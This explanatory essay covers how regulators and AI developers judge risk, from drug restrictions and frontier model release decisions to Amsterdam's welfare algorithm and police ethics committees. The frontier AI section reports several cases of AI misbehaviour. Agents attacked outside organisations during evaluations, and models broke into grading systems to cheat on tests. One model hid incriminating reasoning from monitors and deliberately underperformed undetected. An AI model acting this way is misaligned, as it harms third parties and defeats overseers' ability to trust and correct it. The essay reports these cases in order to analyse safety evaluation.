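Part of the delay came before the companies applied to resume sales. GlaxoSmithKline applied to bring alosetron back in December 2001, more than a year after the withdrawal, and the FDA decided about six months later. In September 2005, Biogen Idec asked to resume selling natalizumab, and it waited about nine months for a decision. The company used the pause in sales to re-examine trial patients, which produced evidence. One can equally argue that the FDA was too slow to restrict alosetron, since the drug stayed on general sale for nine months while reports of injuries accumulated.

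### Restriction in steps

Natalizumab returned in stages. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab* explains that sales and trials stopped together, and that the agency allowed a trial to resume in February 2006 after the re-examination found no further cases. Restricted sales followed in June. The antibody test later let doctors advise some patients to stop taking the drug while keeping it available to others.

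Nuclear regulators work in the other direction, starting with strict requirements and relaxing them gradually. The NRC expects owners to introduce a change more slowly when its effects are uncertain. When engineers sort equipment by its importance to safety, they generally treat a part as important unless there is compelling evidence that it is not.

These steps are useful only if monitoring can detect problems early enough for someone to act. The NRC wants owners to choose measures that show equipment is deteriorating well before it endangers the public, and to plan how they will find and correct the cause. Similarly, under TOUCH, a warning sign on a patient's checklist stops that patient's next infusion.

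The process for returning to use was less orderly for the drugs than for nuclear plants. A plant owner can read in advance what evidence the NRC will want. For alosetron and natalizumab, regulators worked out the conditions for return only after sales had stopped, and in alosetron's case after patients had campaigned. If regulators published the conditions when a restriction began, a company would know which evidence to collect, and it would be harder for either side to change the standard later.

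The drug programmes also depended on control over supply. Biogen Idec could stop sending natalizumab for a patient whose clinic skipped the checklist. An AI developer gives up that kind of control when it publishes a model's weights.

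## How are test scores and expert judgement combined when a frontier model is released?

The NRC can compare a plant's calculated accident frequency with a published limit. AI developers have no such figure for a new model, so they test what it can do, and experts inside the company judge whether its abilities require stronger safeguards. This resembles structured professional judgement more than actuarial scoring, because the experts consider the test scores but don't use a formula to turn them into a decision.

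### Who judges and who decides?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a design common to the safety frameworks of leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or limit a model. It assigns safeguards to each threshold and tests its models to see which thresholds they have reached. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

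OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and may recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leaders make the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these judgements, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

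The group has to judge separately what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. For the second judgement, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for an assessment of how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. But it requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and deciding what is sufficient means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The rules and the people applying them may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. The breach was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. A new team could interpret a threshold written in words more strictly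 or loosely without changing the text.

The EU Code of Practice calls on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to estimate and model "systemic" risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define the state of the art and that experts have not agreed on what it is. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Code and California law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

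### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Neither condition includes a benchmark score, and experts have to decide how many systems count as "many".

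On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Restricting Astra before OpenAI was sure it had crossed the threshold was sensible because a pause is easy to reverse, whereas a stolen or misused model could do lasting damage.

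By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from publicly known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

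OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that could run commands on a computer when someone opened a web file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

The expert-led tests are more relevant to the threshold than the perfect score on ExploitBench, because ExploitBench starts with known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. Even so, one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so the experts had to judge whether Astra's success would carry over to others. Concluding that it would is an extrapolation, but it seems reasonable given how heavily companies defend browsers.

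Later results with a related model make Astra's rating more plausible. In November, OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity, and to help develop attacks on 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model, so these results don't directly confirm Astra's rating, but Mozilla's classifications give some outside support to OpenAI's view of what its newest models can do.

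OpenAI rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical but restricted them differently. It released Astra widely on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with plans to include more defenders later. It offered GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. The Critical rating meant that both models needed strong safeguards, but it did not determine who should have access.

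### How strong was the case for releasing Astra?

The decision to release Astra depended on different tests from the decision to call it Critical. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate isn't the chance of stopping a determined attacker, who can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation only illustrates the difference, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other protections, such as filters and account monitoring.

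OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been running when they attacked Hugging Face, and gave the model a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But if a model makes no attempts in 100 tests, for example, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a serious problem for a model that runs millions of tasks.

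Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the account of the evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the change log, the company clarified how the cheating test related to Astra's training and which alignment tests it had built afterwards. The relation to training matters because a model trained on similar situations may do well on the test without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

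Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

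Deliberate underperformance cannot explain a successful browser hack, so OpenAI's evidence for Astra's Critical rating is fairly secure. The evidence that Astra behaves safely is weaker, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being tested. The case for limiting Astra's cybersecurity functions was therefore stronger than the case that the rest of the model was safe to release.

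### When scores stop telling models apart

Once a model solves every task on a benchmark, a better model cannot score higher. Testers then know that the model can do at least those tasks, but not how much more it can do. A new, harder test may have too few tasks to give a precise estimate. If a model succeeded on 18 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from about 68% to 99%.

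Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks. It solves 40 as intended, fails 30, and in the other 30 breaks into the computer that marks the test and copies the answer. The success rate depends on how the testers count those last 30 attempts.

| How testers count the 30 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| As failures | 40% |
| Left out | 57% |
| As successes | 70% |

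If the developer has set a threshold of 50%, this choice determines whether the model has crossed it. Someone who wants to know how well the model does its assigned work should count cheating as failure. But if the question is whether the model can hack, breaking into the marking computer is strong evidence that it can. Testers should report all three figures and say which one they used for the decision.

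Developers can also compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic added that it had found no new worrying alignment properties in Opus 5. This comparison saves work when the two models differ little, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one.

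Six days after publishing the card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests, which gave it reason to be less confident. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed one of its assessments to "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Incidents can therefore change an expert's view of a model even when its benchmark scores stay the same.

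Another option is to survey the staff who use a model. A developer might ask 20 of its researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague. Their answers could be valuable because they have seen how it handles long, untidy projects that benchmarks leave out. But this is a weak form of expert elicitation, because the researchers may have discussed the model with each other and their employer profits from releasing it. Even if all 20 say no, they could be wrong. The developer could improve the survey by using Cooke's method to weight the researchers' answers. For the seed questions, it could ask them to predict the results of tasks that it will soon know.

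### Holding a model back without a clear threshold

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It later cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use and for inclusion in other products on 17 November, about seven weeks after the halt. The company may have fixed the problem in the newer model, or its leaders may have judged the remaining risk acceptable. The two release dates cannot show which. An outsider would need to know what the researchers had objected to and what evidence later satisfied them.

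OpenAI has since described a more regular process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside customers get it. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue a major reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would become a full safety case, but OpenAI accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because AI systems can behave in new ways as they become more capable.

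Judgement matters even more when a company delays training, because there is no finished model to test. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to this work. It was not responding to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Dario Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

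The "satisfied" standard lets Anthropic respond to problems nobody anticipated, but outsiders cannot check whether the company has met it, and every week of delay costs the company money. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, a fixed rule that is easier to check. Applying the rule requires no forecast, although someone still had to judge that two weeks was long enough to discover a problem.

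### What can outside experts see?

A company's own staff may be too generous when they judge whether its product is safe. Studies by the designers of violence risk tools reported better results than independent studies did, and AI developers also have a financial interest in the outcome. Outside assessors can help, but only if they see the evidence that would change their judgement.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they would get access to some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. METR was to assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo was to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's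 safeguards would detect this.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes terms that gave OpenAI some control over what Apollo could publish. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but could not ask it to remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Apollo could publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could report the refusal. These terms make it harder to suppress a bad result completely, though readers might not see all the evidence behind it.

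Critics say this falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that assessors would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that the field had no standards for such arrangements. The company said it expected to deepen them over time.

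The objection about employees is serious. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and colleagues may hear informal concerns like these before anyone writes a report. An assessor who sees every test result but cannot talk freely to staff could miss them.

OpenAI had earlier planned to consult a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). They would have to deal with attacks if a model helped criminals, so they are affected parties as well as experts. But they can speak for only a small share of the people such attacks could harm.

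### Turning a benchmark into a probability of harm

Developers can use thresholds to judge when a model's abilities have become worrying, but not to estimate how much harm to expect. Murray and colleagues tried to fill part of that gap with the pilot study mentioned earlier. They imagined a criminal group that sends deceptive emails to a large company, installs malicious software (malware), and uses it to steal data or demand a ransom. The study covered only the chance that the group would complete one step, creating and installing working malware after its emails had succeeded. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without help from a language model.

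The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest of the five and 330 minutes on the hardest. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its model could solve. They followed the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes for each task.

On average, the experts thought that models available at the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they estimated a 40% to 65% chance. They disagreed widely. The researchers had invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and only 7 answered every question. The researchers also excluded answers from two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

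The experts saw the 25% figure before they answered, which may have kept their estimates close to it. The researchers could test this by giving half the experts a different starting figure, or none.

Even an accurate answer would cover only part of the harm. The table uses invented figures for the other steps: 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 20% of attempts get past the email stage, and 40% of groups that install malware achieve their aim and cause $5 million of damage.

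| Chance of creating and installing malware | Attempts a year | Successful attacks | Expected damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 200 | 4.0 | $20 million |
| 32.5% | 200 | 5.2 | $26 million |
| 65% | 200 | 10.4 | $52 million |
| 65% | 400 | 20.8 | $104 million |

In the last row, the model also makes attacks cheap enough for criminals to try twice as often. This adds as much damage as the total in the third row, and a test of coding skill could miss it.

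The experts also assumed that the group could use the model's full abilities, either by defeating its safeguards or by running its own copy. Suppose a group has a 65% chance of success with full use of a strong model and a 25% chance if safeguards stop it, and that safeguards stop 70% of groups. The average chance is then 37% (0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 25%). Publishing the model's weights could raise it to 65%. A developer could use this kind of risk estimate to compare two ways of releasing the same model, which a capability threshold alone does not allow.

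### From one step to a full risk estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* extends this approach to a whole attack. Murray and colleagues choose representative scenarios and break them into measurable parts, such as the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each stage, and the damage. They estimate what each part would be without AI. They then decide which evidence, such as a benchmark score, should change that estimate, and experts judge by how much. A computer draws values from each expert's range thousands of times and combines them into a range of possible damage.

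A developer could use the result to say, for example, that it is 90% confident that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. Regulators could compare this figure with a limit, as they do in aviation. A numerical forecast is also easier to prove wrong than a statement that risk has risen "significantly". If the method predicted a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appeared in the following years, the researchers would know to revise it.

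Murray and colleagues accept that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI with which to check such forecasts. They note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks, though it is weaker evidence of what a much more capable model would do. They do not claim that the method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as job losses.

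Experts are also scarce, because few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Murray and colleagues therefore explore using language models as simulated experts, after comparing their estimates with those of human experts. A simulated expert costs little and can answer hundreds of questions without dropping out.

But simulated experts that agree with human experts can still be inaccurate. If the human experts put a risk twice as high as it really is, the simulated ones will too. Adding more simulated experts may not help much, since copies of one language model are likely to share its errors. If ten estimators are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.8, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by only 18%, compared with 72% at a correlation of 0.2. Researchers should therefore test simulated experts on questions with known answers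 and treat ten copies of one model as little more than one expert.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to identify other obstacles. They found that methods from nuclear power have limited use for AI because engineers can usually specify in advance how a plant might fail. A general-purpose model can fail in many more ways, and people can use it for purposes its developer never considered.

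They also compared the scenario method with Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of one event depends on others. These networks are useful because the stages of an attack are often linked. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and have an 80% chance of success at each of two stages, while the rest have a 20% chance. The average chance is 50% at each stage, so someone who treats the stages as independent would expect 25% of groups to complete both. The true figure is 34%, because most of the groups that pass the first stage are skilled. The scenario method can account for this if experts estimate each stage only for groups that have completed the earlier ones. A Bayesian network makes the links explicit, but a large one requires the same small pool of experts to estimate many probabilities.

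According to Jackson and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues place each risk in a band covering a range of probabilities, instead of giving a precise figure, and record the assumptions behind each choice. The bands have stated limits, unlike the "moderate" rating in structured professional judgement, so two experts can discover when they mean different things by the same rating.

Malcolm Murray, who helped develop the scenario method, also co-wrote the workshop report, so its comparison of the two methods is not fully independent. The report does acknowledge that much remains unsolved, and it recommends independent evaluation and institutions that can keep risk estimates up to date.

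Even without a reliable estimate of total risk, breaking an attack into steps can show a developer what to find out next. If experts agree about a model's effect on malware but differ tenfold over how many more criminals would attempt an attack, the developer would learn more from studying how often criminals already try to use its models for attacks than from running another coding benchmark.

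## Where have affected people had a say in whether an AI system is used?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide internally when to hold a model back, and most of the people affected have no part in the decision. Some public bodies have involved affected people more, partly because those people are easier to identify. When an algorithm screens welfare applications, for example, they are the applicants. They have usually had an advisory role, the weakest of the four powers described earlier. Officials have changed systems in response to their advice but kept the final decision.

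### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, though the investigations may delay money the applicant badly needs.

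In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more of the applications with errors. Smart Check calculated an actuarial score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. An employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

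The designers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, which may not have been reliable training data. More than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The labels also reflected city staff's judgement, so any prejudice in old decisions could carry over into the score.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Staff presented the project in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, the council thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, and called the project disproportionate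 because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The last objection combines a fact with a value judgement. If 3 applications in 100 are fraudulent and the city flags 7, at least 4 of those 7 are not fraudulent, however good the algorithm is. Some of the four may contain honest mistakes worth correcting. But no accuracy test can show whether catching the other three justifies scoring all 100.

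The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all given their approval. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there had been "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. But the council's objections were specific enough for the developers to act on some of them.

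### Choosing who bears the mistakes

The city also had to decide what counted as a fair algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much this choice mattered. The table gives its figures for the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
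| Share flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share not worth investigating among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures and for Dutch applicants on the third. This can happen when the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. With such a difference, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

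The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Statistics cannot settle who should suffer from a tool's mistakes, so benefit recipients had at least as good a claim as data scientists to make this choice. But the Participation Council had no power to decide, and it stopped engaging with the project after six months.

In 2022 the city tried the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, had tended to wrongly flag Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. They also wrongly flagged women more often than men.

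The data scientists then gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more weight to those who had not. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities but widened the one between full-time parents and everyone else. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that this would be hard to detect.

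### The pilot and the decision to stop

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, reversing the earlier bias. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

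According to a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to tell which account of performance is right, because the journalists' reports differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, the city could compare the model only with earlier results. Both accounts are consistent with the city being unable to rule out discrimination.

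Smart Check was trained on data in which suspicious cases were far more common than in real life, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. That could explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised the threshold. The reversal in the bias is harder to explain, and a higher threshold would not necessarily have fixed it.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve the model. The elected city council endorsed the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

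According to openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation was crucial during development, and the politicians who ended the project shared the Participation Council's concerns. But Groot Wassink acted 20 months after the council's advice, when the pilot had gone badly and de Zwart had also recommended stopping. Although the council clearly influenced which variables Smart Check used, the pilot's results better explain why the city abandoned it.

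Stopping Smart Check also left applicants subject to the caseworkers' biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with different problems, such as living costs rising faster than benefits. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city would not have heard these ideas if it had only asked benefit recipients to approve or reject Smart Check.

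The city council abolished the Participation Council soon afterwards, in January 2024. In its notice, the city explained that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city planned to replace it and to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients in the meantime. The notice does not mention Smart Check, but a group is in a weak position to resist the body it advises if its existence depends on that body.

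### The West Midlands Police ethics committee

West Midlands Police, in England, has had outside advice on its data tools since 2019. Its Data Ethics Committee includes police representatives, lay members and academics from fields such as law, computer science and philosophy. It meets every three months and can advise the force to approve, change or reject a project, or to provide more information. It can also advise whether to continue a project already in use. The chief constable makes the final decision, and the committee has no budget or powers of its own.

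For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people and studied the committee's records. One project they describe, Most Serious Violence, was meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. Its developers reported a figure of 54% for its predictions, which the committee repeatedly told them was not good enough. The developers later found a coding error and realised that the true figure was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee's concerns.

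The committee also influenced a tool that forecasts whether known offenders will move on to more harmful crimes. Because of its concerns about bias, the developers removed records of police searches that had found nothing. A police representative said that removing such data had not reduced accuracy. The committee had more trouble with records of people whom police suspected but had not charged. The force left these out at first, but an internal evaluation in 2022 recommended including them. Some members worried about the presumption of innocence, and discussions were still going on in 2024.

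An advisory committee can miss technical problems. In tests covering September 2021 to April 2022, this tool had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 93%, but its positive predictive value was only 38%, so it was wrong about 62 of every 100 people it flagged. The positive predictive value had fallen since the original tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on this from the committee in the minutes. Members who can judge whether false alarms are acceptable may still need a statistician to tell them how many to expect.

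Accounts differ on whether the committee's advice was usually followed. One police interviewee could not think of a recommendation they had ignored, and another complained that finished tools were waiting for the committee's permission, although the rules did not require it. But a committee member said that developers sometimes made revisions that failed to address the problem. Outsiders cannot easily check, because no public document systematically records what happened to each recommendation. Marion Oswald, who led the research, also chaired the committee, so an independent study would be more convincing.

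The committee is not a good example of affected people having a say either. Its members are mostly professionals, and Oswald and colleagues conclude that it needs genuine representation from the community. Timing is also a common problem. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) reports that British police ethics committees often consist of volunteers and often see projects only after a force has invested heavily in them. In Amsterdam, officials told elected councillors about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start.

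Researchers have tried consulting people earlier. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) asked small mixed groups, drawn from 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics, to rate 13 possible uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk. All three groups that rated live facial recognition called it a medium risk, suitable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated tools for predicting whether an individual will offend called the risk unacceptable.

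The participants objected more to the idea of such predictions than to how well the tools worked, so a higher AUC would not have changed their minds. The organisers recruited mainly through a programme on racial disparities in policing, so the result doesn't show what the public or most police officers think. Still, it shows that police staff, community representatives and academics can agree on a limit before anyone spends money on a system.

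### What the law requires

Several legal instruments require public bodies to consider affected people but do not let them decide whether a system is used. For example, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments fill in themselves before using software to make or support administrative decisions. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement.

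Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies and some private companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, but the article does not give those groups a veto. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing risks to human rights and democracy, includes a step for consulting stakeholders, but nobody is legally required to follow it.

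An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises the EU AI Act for largely leaving developers and deployers to assess risks without outside involvement. It notes that American guidance requires federal agencies to involve affected people in the design of AI systems but lets the agencies decide how, so an agency could comply by holding a single meeting late in the project. Amsterdam's experience suggests that more paperwork would not solve this problem. The city completed data protection and human rights assessments for Smart Check but still went ahead with it against the Participation Council's advice.

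A right to appeal afterwards does not fully replace a say beforehand. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions about welfare and did not change their basic opposition. An appeal may correct a mistake, but someone who thinks the city should not score applicants at all would have to object before scoring begins.

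### Asking the public about general-purpose models

A model like ChatGPT has so many uses that it is much harder to say who should be consulted about it. One answer is to ask a cross-section of the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an attempt to do this, in which OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond.

Over two weeks in June 2023, a sample of 1,000 Americans answered a question about how to make AI safe for the public. The sample was chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants saw two possible answers at a time and picked the one they preferred, and they could also add their own. Software then ranked all 136 answers by how often participants picked each one.

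Participants wrote only 44 of the statements, but these included the top five. The highest-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The second was that AI should be sufficiently regulated, and the last was that regulation should be scrapped and AI left to "run wild". On average, statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above those about any specific type of harm. Among the harms, participants were most concerned about misuse, such as misinformation and violence.

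Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI. One said she could see herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT and feared that people would lose the ability to think critically. The Collective Intelligence Project's recommendations to companies included testing for overreliance, monitoring models after release, sharing data on how people use them and creating regular forums for public input.

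OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation. It mentioned work already under way on AI literacy and public input, and promised to support research in line with the recommendations. It did not commit to restricting a model or to a deadline for any of the changes. The exercise may have influenced OpenAI's research, but nothing in the company's published response suggests that the exercise changed a release decision.

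The method would also have made it difficult for participants to ask for such a restriction. The organisers removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They wanted results a developer could use, and had designed the exercise mainly to choose which risks to test for. But in Amsterdam and in the policing workshop, some of the most important objections were to using the system at all. A developer cannot learn how common such views are from a consultation that removes them.

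A ranking also does not show how much risk people would accept. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should help people and not hurt them, so that statement will win many comparisons without guiding a hard decision. This may partly explain why general statements about governance ranked above specific harms. To learn what trade-off people would accept, OpenAI would have to describe a realistic choice, such as a model that speeds up medical research but makes cyberattacks slightly more common, and vary the size of each effect, as the FDA did for weight-loss devices.

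### Does participation work better for a particular use?

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that exercises like this one have a built-in limit, which they call the "participatory ceiling". People contribute most when they know the setting in which a system will operate, but developers can adapt a foundation model to many tasks in many settings. Nobody can list all of its uses or the people they will affect, and the companies that build it are not accountable to any particular community.

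Developers already gather people's views in several ways. In one common training method, paid workers choose the better of two answers, but the developer decides what "better" means. In a project by Anthropic, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model to follow. This gave them more influence over the model's behaviour, but no say in whether the company should develop the model or what data it should use.

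Suresh and colleagues therefore propose involving people at two more specific levels, built on the general model as a house is built on its foundation. At the "subfloor", people in one field, such as reproductive health, agree on shared rules and technical tools. Each new project in the field could then start from those rules. The "surface" is a particular use, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. Here, patients and doctors could say which answers would be dangerous and when the chatbot should send someone to a clinic.

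Smart Check gives this argument some support. The Participation Council could identify particular variables that worried it because it knew who would face an investigation and what that would involve. A sample of the general public would have struggled to give such detailed advice about a foundation model. But while asking people about a specific use makes their advice more informed, it doesn't give them more power, and the council still could not stop the project.

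The argument is weaker for harms to outsiders. Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked had not chosen to use the models for the tasks that harmed them. Even a well-run consultation about a customer-service or fertility chatbot built on the same models would have had no reason to include them. The harm also came from how the developers tested the models, which is decided at the foundation level.

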